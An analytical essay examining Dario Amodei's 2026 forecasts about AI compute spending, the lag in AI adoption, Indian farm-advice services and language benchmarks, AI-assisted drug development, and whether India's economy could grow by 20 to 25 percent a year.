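Amodei answered that a company has to order compute a year or two before using it. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. On that assumption, Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year in early 2026, with delivery starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over a five-year commitment. The table shows what would happen if revenue fell short.

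| Revenue growth | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against compute costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion a year |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion a year |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion a year |

Amodei said that no hedge could save Anthropic from bankruptcy even in the $800 billion case. So the company bought enough computing power to do well if growth was strong, but not enough to serve all its customers if growth stayed at tenfold. He accused unnamed competitors of "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

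This caution fits the odds he gave Patel. The $1 trillion order would pay off only if the geniuses arrived by 2027 and started earning almost at once. Amodei thought there was only an even chance that they would arrive within one to three years, and that the trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or five at most. Anyone with those beliefs should refuse the order, but so should someone who expects the geniuses in 2035, which is why Patel told him that his worldview seemed compatible with a ten-year wait. Amodei replied that this was "just not my view", and that he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

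Patel's better objection was that geniuses don't need customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked in return whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve substantially more than $300 billion. He has a point about training. If ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, going from $300 billion to $1 trillion raises it by only about half that amount. His reply is weaker for running the finished model, because 3.3 times as many chips can run 3.3 times as many geniuses, and forgoing the extra ones would be a large loss if each is worth as much as Amodei says. He also said that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. That is reason enough not to order that much, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic bought less than its rivals.

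Anthropic's spending plans suggested that it expected fast progress. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centers, about five times its annual revenue at the time. Fortune reported larger plans at Amazon, which expected to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone, and Alphabet, which gave $185 billion as its upper limit, but both companies are much larger than Anthropic and also build data centers for other businesses to rent.

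The spending therefore shows that, as Amodei said, he expected very fast growth and was unsure of the timing by at least a year. It can't show whether he was right to expect geniuses by 2029. He was too cautious about revenue, at least at first. In February he guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year, but by September Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, according to Todd. Tenfold annual growth from January would have brought it to only $50 billion to $60 billion by then.

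## Why economic effects lag behind capabilities

Rahul Matthan opened the fireside conversation by asking Amodei whether he had retreated. Amodei had said in the keynote that a country of geniuses was close, but Matthan said Amodei had slightly backed away from that on Patel's podcast days earlier by saying that its impact on society would take a long time. People had expected to build AGI and be "finished and done with it".

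According to Digital Watch's transcript, Amodei described a "duality" between what AI can do and how long it takes to spread. He said that even if AI had stopped improving that day, its economic impact could still have grown much larger, because companies take time to adopt anything. He expected the delays to be longer in developing countries.

He had made similar points in his 2023 interview with Patel and in his 2024 essay, so this wasn't really a retreat. But he left the delay out of the keynote, and anyone who heard only that speech could easily have mistaken his forecast for an economic one.

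### Two exponentials

Amodei had explained this more fully to Patel, describing a fast exponential in the models' capability, followed by another in their spread through the economy. He expects them to spread faster than any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast".

Most of the delays Amodei described occur inside large companies. A developer working alone can install Claude Code and start using it the same day. At a large company, lawyers have to approve it, security and compliance staff have to clear it, and someone has to set up the accounts. Executives have to decide that it is worth the price, $50 million in his example, then explain it to managers two levels down, who plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. People have to change how they work, and the company may have to rewrite old software that gets in the way. AI can do the rewriting, he said, but someone still has to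 instruct it. As a result, startups adopt a new product many months before a large food company does.

Such delays matter more when the technology improves quickly. Suppose a company takes nine months to approve and introduce a model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR measured in November, the best model available by then can handle tasks nearly six times as long as the one the company has just introduced. A company can reduce this gap by approving a supplier once and switching to each new model as it comes out, but its staff then have to keep learning what the latest one can do.

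Amodei's evidence for the second exponential was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold a year to about $10 billion. Patel put the world's wages at upwards of $50 trillion, 5,000 times that revenue. Anthropic's revenue would reach $50 trillion in 3.7 years if it kept growing tenfold a year, or in 7.8 years if it grew threefold, the low end of what Amodei thought a country of geniuses might sustain. No company will earn as much as all the world's workers, but the calculation gives an idea of how fast Amodei thinks the second exponential could be, even though he describes it as "not infinitely fast."

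Anthropic's revenue is only a rough measure of diffusion, because it also rises when Anthropic wins customers from OpenAI or when a company pays for licenses that its staff hardly use.

### Whether diffusion is an excuse

Patel told Amodei that diffusion is "cope", something people say when a model can't do a job. He argued that if AI could do the work, it should spread more easily than new employees do, and companies hire people all the time despite the trouble. A new employee takes months to learn the business, he said, while an AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share the information with its other copies. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but once they have tested one AI model they can deploy as many identical copies as they like.

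Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code. It is very easy to set up and Anthropic does everything it can to promote it, but large banks and drug companies still adopt it later than startups do. This is good evidence because the product is the same everywhere, so a missing ability can't explain the difference in timing.

But slow diffusion doesn't explain Patel's experience. His podcast has no procurement department to delay adoption, yet he still pays people to pick clips from transcripts. If even small, enthusiastic users don't give AI a job, it probably can't do that job well enough; if they do and large companies don't, slow diffusion is the more likely reason. By this test, slow diffusion is now largely what limits AI's use in programming, while in much other office work AI's capabilities are still a limit too. For example, slow diffusion can't explain why the best models fell short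 of Epoch AI's standards for its own staff.

Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out that companies already rely on contracts, payrolls, references, managers, and laws that determine who is responsible when a human employee does damage. They are only starting to develop equivalents for an AI agent that can read all of their files.

### The precedent of electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much longer delay than Amodei does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people and institutions take time to change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

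Electricity is the usual example of this lag. A factory in 1890 typically had one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant putting up a new building. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and more than half by 1920.

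Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people have adopted generative AI as quickly as the headline figures suggest. About 40 percent of American adults had used it by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user in the first figure and hardly affects the second.

Which side is right depends largely on how much of the delay AI can remove by itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can rewrite old software, prepare a training course and fill in most of a security questionnaire. If tasks like these cause most of the delay, Amodei has good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. AI can do much less about a regulator's caution or a hospital's fear of being sued. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger in medicine and government, while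 Amodei's is stronger in software, the source of most of his examples.

### Nilekani and the farmers

Nandan Nilekani has spent much of his career on the kind of delay that better software doesn't remove. He told Matthan that diffusion is "a different ballgame" from building models, and that it takes institutions, policy, negotiations with incumbents, and trust. His authority comes from Aadhaar, which has 1.4 billion people enrolled, and from UPI, India's system for instant payments by phone, which handles about 20 billion transactions a month. (Outlook India reported ten times as many.)

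A day later Shankar Maruwada, who heads the EkStep Foundation, asked an audience at the summit who used UPI, and most people raised a hand. When he asked who understood how it worked, very few did. Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026) reports his explanation that people stop thinking of something as technology once it is part of their lives.

Nilekani's main example was MahaVISTAAR, a farm-advice service in the state of Maharashtra. Farmers ask questions by voice or text, in Marathi or a local dialect. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), the service translates the question if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department, and replies with a short, sourced answer specific to the farmer's village or district. Most questions are about pests, prices and the weather.

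Maharashtra's AI advice service for farmers took nine months to build. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) describes the AI model as the smaller part of the work. Thirty organizations had to agree on who would supply data and who would be responsible for the advice, and the team had to catch dangerous errors, such as a wrong pesticide dose, before farmers saw them. Ethiopia then built a similar service in three months using what Maharashtra had learned. The Indian dairy cooperative Amul built one in three weeks for 3.6 million farmers who share 1,400 vets.

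The time fell by about 92 percent, from nine months to three weeks. Some of that surely came from shared experience, but the three projects weren't equally hard. Amul is a single organization, so it had far fewer parties to bring together than Maharashtra did, and it already had records of its members' cattle and milk. AI models also improved between the first project and the last. All three figures measure the time to launch a service, which is much easier to shorten than the time to raise a farmer's income.

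It is also unclear how many farmers use MahaVISTAAR. Nilekani reported 2.5 million downloads in February, and in March EkStep counted more than 3 million users among the state's 16 million farmers. A state minister told the assembly in June that it served 4 million, according to *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech* (2026), but in August the World Bank reported more than 3 million downloads. Even on the highest figure, three quarters of the state's farmers don't have the app, and many people who download an app open it only once.

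The national government launched its own version, Bharat-VISTAAR, in February. Farmers can reach it by calling 155261 from any phone, without an app or the internet. It began in Hindi and English, with 11 Indian languages planned, according to the Free Press Journal. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), a page from the government's policy institute, counts over 140 million farmers as "connected". India has only about that many farms, so the figure is probably the number of farmers the service is meant to reach. In November, nine months after the launch, Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ ఆధారిత వ్యవసాయ సేవలకు ‘భారత్‌ విస్తార్‌’* (2026) reported that the state of Telangana was taking steps to offer the service in Telugu.

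### A hundred pathways

The day before the fireside conversation, Nilekani and his partners launched a plan to produce 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030. Each pathway consists of a playbook for the next adopter to follow and a reusable toolkit of code, tests, data agreements and safety checks. The plan's founders include Anthropic, Google's foundation, the Gates Foundation, the United Nations Development Programme and the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya.

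The plan addresses a problem that Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation described at the summit. He said he had seen thousands of small pilot projects across government ministries, each building its own version of the same thing. The Atlantic Council calls this "AI pilot purgatory" and thinks most of the developing world is stuck in it. Esther Dweck, a Brazilian minister, blamed procurement rules that favor the lowest price and risk. Civil servants who try something new and fail may have to answer to auditors.

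A ministry can learn from a playbook what worked elsewhere, but a playbook can't change the rules that Dweck described. EkStep compares AI with electricity and says electricity's benefits took fifty years to spread because each adopter had to rediscover how to use it. That was part of the problem, but factory owners also had working steam engines they didn't want to scrap, and a playbook wouldn't have changed that.

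In March EkStep said several pathways were already live, but its evidence was still the three farm projects, of which it called Maharashtra's the most fully documented. To reach 100 pathways by the end of 2030, the partners would have to finish one about every two and a half weeks. In October Nilekani again predicted that India would lead in bringing AI to people on a large scale, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026).

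### How well AI works in Indian languages

A farm-advice service is of little use to farmers if it works poorly in their language. Matthan asked Amodei about Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had just released with improvements in ten Indian languages. Amodei said that many farmers speak one of the less common regional languages. He said models were not yet as good in those languages as in English, but that he wanted them to be.

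In the largest languages, the best models now do almost as well as they do in English on at least one kind of test. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares each model's scores on a set of general-knowledge questions with its score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 99.4 percent of its English score in Hindi and 99.2 percent in Bengali. Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, gets 96.6 and 95.4 percent. Cheap models matter because a free service for millions of farmers can't easily afford the best one. Hindi and Bengali are the only Indian languages in the comparison.

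Independent tests with more languages and more practical tasks show larger gaps:

| Test | What models do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IndicParam | Answer questions in 11 less-resourced languages | GPT-5 gets about 45 percent |
| IndicDBBench | Turn a request into a database query | GPT-5.6 Luna scores 6.5 points lower than in English |
| MILU 1.5 | Answer questions in English and Indian languages | All 10 models do better in English |
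| L3Cube-IndicQuest v2 | Recall facts | English is usually ahead, but no longer always |

The lowest score comes from *IndicParam* (2025), whose languages range from Gujarati and Marathi to much smaller ones such as Bodo and Santali. ThePrint used the GPT-5 result to warn that AI might become another technology that separates English speakers from everyone else. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the strongest models have since narrowed the gap considerably, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), which reports the MILU results. The paper also reports that the gap depends on the task. The strongest models' mathematics scores differed by no more than about three points across twelve Indian languages, but leading models' instruction-following scores differed by 8.5 to 11.6 points.

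Training models specially for Indian languages hasn't yet closed the gap with English. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), Sarvam 105B, one such model, scored 7 points lower in five Indian languages than in English, a slightly larger gap than GPT-5.6 Luna's. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), the smaller Sarvam 30B scored lower than Google's Gemma 4 31B in every language. Broad ability seems to matter at least as much as local training, so general progress in AI should help Indian users too. But these benchmarks test written language, and a farmer who calls a helpline may speak a dialect, mix in Hindi or English, and be hard to hear over a tractor.

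### From a discovery to a cure

The gap between capability and benefit is easiest to measure in medicine, where Amodei also promised the most. In the keynote, he spoke of curing diseases that have been incurable for thousands of years. Curing a disease requires discovering a treatment, testing it on people, getting it approved, manufacturing it and delivering it. AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others.

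Amodei gave Patel two examples. The COVID vaccine reached everyone, he said, but it took a year and a half. The world has had a polio vaccine for 50 years and still hasn't eradicated the disease.

Both examples support his point more strongly than he suggested. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine in two days in January 2020, drawing on years of earlier research, and American regulators authorized it that December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. By mid-2021, only about a quarter of the world's people had received a dose of any COVID vaccine, and in the poorest countries only about 1 percent had. India, one of the largest vaccine manufacturers, had stopped most exports that spring because its own people were dying.

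The first polio vaccine came out in 1955. India recorded its last case of wild polio in 2011, after campaigns that sent more than two million vaccinators from door to door. The wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where conflict and distrust hinder vaccination. Amodei called polio the most difficult case and doesn't expect most uses of AI to spread that slowly.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is the best current example of how AI contributes to developing an ordinary drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule.

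| Stage | Moderna's COVID vaccine | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 2 days | About 18 months, from 2019 |
| First trial in people | March 2020 | Late 2021 |
| Start of Phase 3 | July 2020 | September 2026 |
| Approval | December 2020 (emergency use) | 2029 or 2030, if things go well |

Insilico finished discovery and design in 18 months, a stage that often takes several years. But if regulators approve the drug in 2029 or 2030, the whole process will have taken ten or eleven years, and that stage will account for only about a seventh of it. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did discovery and design instantly would make the whole process only about 17 percent faster.

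The approval date is the lead investigator's estimate, and the drug may still fail. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but few patients received that dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

Amodei's answer to this problem, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics bear him out. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of evidence, a simple trial needs about

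n = 15.7 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect compared with the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 392 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. If AI finds much better drugs, researchers can show that they work with much smaller trials. Amodei thought that about a year from start to finish per drug would be fast enough for a century of progress in five to ten years.

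Making a drug more effective doesn't make its safety easier to prove. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients. If a side effect takes five years to appear, researchers must follow patients for at least that long to find it. Regulators can accept a higher risk of undetected side effects for a fatal disease than for a mild one, so a treatment for lung scarring could win approval much sooner than a pill that healthy people take for decades.

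AI could also help by raising the share of drugs that succeed in human trials, even if no trial ran faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter these trials never reach the market. If AI doubled the share that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, but the benefit to patients would still begin to show only when the trials ended.

### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on what counts as using it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2023. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI. The two surveys used different questions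 and covered different firms, so neither figure disproves the other.

The European share grew by about half in 2025, while Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold. Some of that difference comes from Anthropic's own success, but spending can also rise much faster than the number of users when firms that already have AI use far more of it. Firms had plenty of room to increase their use. Two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but the average across all of them was only 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

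AI companies could publish much better data, because they can see what customers do with their models. At the summit, several pledged to release anonymized figures on adoption before the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

The executives in the survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the following three years, or just under half a percent a year. They help decide how quickly their firms adopt AI, so their expectations deserve some weight. But they answered before any model could complete a task that takes a person a week.

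## Could India's economy grow by 20 or 25 percent a year?

India's economy could grow by 20 or 25 percent a year only if machines took over most physical as well as mental work and could quickly build more machines. Some economic models allow for such growth, but no large economy has come close to it for long. India's growth rate was just under 8 percent in the autumn of 2026.

### How a question became a prediction

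Near the end of the fireside conversation, Rahul Matthan asked Amodei how he would rewrite *Machines of Loving Grace* for India. Amodei discussed medical research first, then growth. In Digital Watch's transcript, he calls India "one of the few places in the world where I wonder" whether there could be "20 or 25 percent growth". He added that this "sounds absurd, is unknown anywhere in the world". His reasons for considering it anyway were India's technical ability, its eagerness to adopt AI, and its room for catch-up growth, the fast growth of a poorer country as it adopts methods richer ones already use. He didn't say when such growth might start or how long it might last.

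Matthan immediately asked Nilekani how governments could unlock the growth "that Dario dreams of". Nilekani said he didn't know about 25 percent, but "if I get 10, I'll be happy".

Some reports made the remark sound more certain than it was. Business Today (2026) called it "a very ambitious prediction" and quoted Amodei as saying that India had a lot of "ketchup growth" to do. Voice&Data's *AI Impact Summit Nilekani and Amodei debate AI diffusion in India* reported that he "suggested" AI could help India reach such rates, whereas Dataquest's *Nilekani and Amodei on building India as the use case capital* kept the word "wondered". Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) quoted the sentence about India accurately but changed the one before it, from Amodei wondering whether AI might bring rich countries 10 percent growth to him saying that it could.

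Amodei wondered whether India's economy could grow by 20 or 25 percent a year, but he gave no odds. Someone can wonder about an outcome while giving it only a 5 percent chance, so slower growth in India won't prove Amodei wrong.

### Where the figure comes from

The 20 percent figure comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei called it a "dream scenario" for the developing world and "not what happens by default". It was his guess for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late 20th century, and he thought AI advisers might help other countries match or beat that precedent for the first half. He gave no calculation for the second half.

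He also wrote that he was less confident about growth than about inventions, because economies involve many human constraints, including corruption and weak institutions. In New Delhi he left out these reservations and raised the upper figure to 25 percent.

The essay's arithmetic is a little optimistic. An economy growing 20 percent a year becomes 6.2 times as large in ten years. That would raise sub-Saharan Africa from the essay's figure of $2,000 per person to about $12,400, roughly China's level, but only if its population stopped growing. Amodei also wrote that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, which is at about $75,000 per person. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000. India starts at about $2,800 and would reach about $16,000.

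Days before the summit, Amodei had described a much worse outcome to Patel. He thought AI might bring growth of 10 to 20 percent a year overall, but he worried that growth could be 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, and not much higher than now elsewhere. According to *Read With Me*, Chiang's notes on his January interview at Davos, he imagined about 10 million people forming a "zeroth world" cut off from everyone else. An economy that grows by 50 percent a year is 58 times as large after a decade, so even a small head start would soon become a very large gap.

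Patel had also raised an objection that applies to the remark about India. He said catch-up growth has worked because poor countries had underused workers whom foreign capital and know-how could put to work. If AI makes labor plentiful everywhere, investors lose that reason to come. Amodei answered that companies could build data centers in Africa, and that some of the new AI-driven drug companies could start in developing countries, with local people supervising the models. He didn't explain why investors would choose those places. Data centers also employ few people, and their profits go to owners who may live abroad. Amodei needed a better answer because catch-up growth was one of his main reasons for optimism about India.

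### What 25 percent growth would take

Economists often describe an economy with the formula

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads and so on), and L is labor. A is productivity, or how much the economy gets out of a given amount of capital and labor. The number a measures how strongly output responds to capital, and 0.4 is a reasonable value for India. For growth rates, the formula becomes a sum:

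growth of Y = growth of A + 0.4 × growth of K + 0.6 × growth of L

Suppose that labor grows by 1 percent a year and capital keeps pace with output. Growth of 7 percent then includes 2.8 points from capital and 0.6 from labor, which leaves 3.6 for productivity. Growth of 25 percent includes 10 points from capital and the same 0.6 from labor, so productivity has to rise by 14.4 percent a year. (The sum is an approximation that works best for small changes. With annual compounding, the figure is about 13.6.)

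The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the country's capital is worth three years of its output. To increase that capital by 25 percent a year, the country has to add capital worth three quarters of each year's output.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Size after ten years | Productivity growth needed | Net investment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 10.2 years | 2.0 times | 3.6 percent | 21 percent of GDP |
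| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 5.4 percent | 30 percent of GDP |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | 11.4 percent | 60 percent of GDP |
| 25 percent | 3.1 years | 9.3 times | 14.4 percent | 75 percent of GDP |

India's productivity has never grown at anything like these rates for long. In *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Finger and Suphaphiphat (2026) estimate that much more innovation could add almost 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, an increase of nearly 40 percent over the long-term average. That implies an average of about 1.5 percent, a tenth of the productivity growth needed for the economy to grow by 25 percent a year. India's economy has grown faster than this average alone would allow because its capital has grown faster than its output and its workers have become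 better educated.

The investment is just as hard to imagine. If 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, replacing it takes 15 percent of GDP on top of the 75 percent for new capital, which leaves Indians a tenth of their output for food, clothes, health care and everything else. India now invests about a third of its GDP, and China invested a little under half at its peak. Foreigners could pay for some of it, but India's GDP is about $4 trillion, so the new capital alone would take $3 trillion in the first year and $28 trillion a year a decade later, which is roughly what the whole world saves today.

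AI could change this result by invalidating its assumptions. The easiest to overturn is the 1 percent growth in labor, because an AI that does a person's job counts as labor too. India has roughly 600 million workers, so increasing its labor by 25 percent means adding the equivalent of 150 million in the first year. If a million copies of a model do the work of 42 million people, as in the earlier rough calculation, fewer than 4 million copies would be enough. With capital and labor both growing by 25 percent, output would grow by 25 percent without any rise in productivity. But labor includes physical work such as harvesting wheat and laying bricks, which copies of a model can't do without robots.

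AI would also have to get much more out of each building and machine. If India kept investing a third of its GDP, its capital could grow by 25 percent a year only if each rupee of capital produced 0.90 rupees of output a year, compared with 0.33 now. Better scheduling could keep factories and trucks busy for more hours, but it is harder to see how AI could almost triple the output from houses, roads and power lines.

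The last assumption is that a stays at 0.4. That number is well below 1 because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If machines could run themselves, a would rise, and the models that predict explosive growth depend on that rise.

### The fastest growth on record

China has the best growth record of any large country. Its economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978 and became about 20 times as large. In its best years, growth reached only about 14 or 15 percent. At 25 percent a year, India would match those three decades of growth in about 13 and a half years.

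Amodei was wrong that no country has grown this fast. Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began pumping offshore oil in December 2019. Its economy grew by roughly 43, 20, 63, 34 and 44 percent in the years 2020 to 2024. Growth averaged 40 percent a year and made the economy 5.4 times as large. Equatorial Guinea's economy more than doubled in 1997, also because of oil. Countries recovering from a war can also grow very fast for a year or two.

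These cases don't help his argument much. Foreign companies built Guyana's oil industry on a few ships far out at sea, so GDP could soar while most Guyanese kept working as before. A large share of the income also belongs to the oil companies. To grow by 25 percent, India would have to add $1 trillion of output in a year, about 40 times Guyana's whole economy, and no single industry could provide that. A poor country full of foreign-owned data centers might resemble Guyana, with GDP growing very fast and ordinary people's incomes changing much less.

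### Models in which growth explodes

Economists who study this question usually define explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) concluded that such growth was plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

His argument starts from the growth rate of world output, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. One explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, output per person in those countries has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. If AI could replace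 people in both production and research, higher output would pay for more AI systems instead of more children, and the loop could start again.

Davidson was cautious about this. A simple curve that fits the last 12,000 years implies infinite output by 2047, so it must eventually fail. In the best survey he could find, every economist thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey didn't mention advanced AI, and the economists didn't consider themselves especially expert at such long forecasts. Davidson also thought it quite plausible that growth would stagnate, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of researchers will grow more slowly.

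In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that no one could yet be highly confident such growth would follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods.

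The mathematics is simplest in Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the main models. If machines can do everything that people can, the formula for output becomes

Y = AK + BL

Machines produce output without workers, and some of that output can be more machines. A now measures how many machines one machine can build in a year, and B measures how many one worker can build. Growth no longer depends on how fast the population grows.

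Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy that needs no workers but has a fixed supply of land and other natural resources. In the long run, its output grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by the share of income that goes to the owners of those resources. They put this share at no more than 5 percent, so output grows at least 20 times as fast as productivity. When capital receives a third of income and workers the rest, output grows only 1.5 times as fast as productivity. If no workers were needed, productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year, less than India's long-term average, would therefore be enough for 25 percent growth.

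This is the strongest theoretical case for Amodei's figure, but it requires machines that can do "everything", including cooking, nursing and wiring houses as well as writing software. They must also reproduce quickly, which again raises the problem of getting 0.90 rupees of output from each rupee of capital. Trammell and Korinek say that automating research alone may not be enough, so AI that builds its own successors wouldn't necessarily cause explosive growth in the rest of the economy.

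Even if these models are right, it isn't clear why India would be special. In a world economy growing by 30 percent a year, a country growing by 25 percent would be falling behind.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in economics. He started from studies suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of each by about 15 percent, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade. To grow by 25 percent a year from such gains alone, India would need one about every 11 days.

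*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that even low estimates can be too high, because most of the evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and savings on harder tasks will probably be smaller. But Acemoglu's figures come from studies of models from 2023 or earlier, which could not do a task that takes a skilled person a week. Although his estimate is a reasonable guide to what those models could do for the economy, it is a poor guide to what powerful AI could do.

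The argument about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss because it also applies to much better AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that limit everything else "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

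Amdahl's law shows roughly how large that majority has to be. At 7 percent growth, India's economy doubles in ten years. At 25 percent, it would become 9.3 times as large, so AI would have to multiply output by another 4.7. Even if AI works instantly and everyone it frees moves to the remaining work, it has to do 79 percent of all the work. Desk work can't make up that much of the work in a country where over 40 percent of workers are farmers. This version of the argument is strict because it assumes that people can never substitute something abundant for something scarce. In reality, a patient may accept a video call in place of a visit to a clinic.

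*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data to estimate how strong such limits have been. On a given task, machines' productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Moving tasks from people to machines has therefore raised output, and it accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But tasks that still need people have kept overall growth slow.

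The results of Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend heavily on how fast machines improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one result in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, everything improves like computer chips and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who reports this scenario in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

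Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI can do the last and most awkward tasks, many of which are physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name partly from the observation that moving and perceiving, which people find easy, are hard for machines. In its model, people keep their place in the economy if even one essential physical task stays impossible to automate. But the paper assumes that physical bottlenecks exist and doesn't show that they will last. Amodei told Patel that once models have the necessary skills, they will revolutionize robot design and control, and that he would "maybe tack on another year or two" for robots to spread. That seems very fast, since the robots have to be manufactured.

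Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, is much more cautious. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicts growth of 3 to 5 percent rather than 20 to 30, because digital change is hard to bring into the physical world. India already grows faster than that, so he was presumably thinking of richer countries.

All of these limits apply to countries that already use the best methods available, and India doesn't. Its output per person, adjusted for local prices, is about an eighth of America's, so it could grow a great deal just by copying. The East Asian economies could also copy, by buying foreign machines and hiring foreign engineers, but their fastest sustained growth was about 10 percent a year. For India to do much better, AI would have to supply something besides know-how. India would also run out of methods to copy once it caught up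 with the United States, which would take ten or eleven years at 25 percent growth.

### India's economy in 2026

India was already one of the fastest-growing large economies. Its output in July to September 2026 was 7.9 percent higher than a year before, according to Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026). Growth in the same quarter of 2025 was 8.1 percent, so there was no sign that it had accelerated since the summit. It is too early to expect that, because Amodei's scenario begins after powerful AI arrives.

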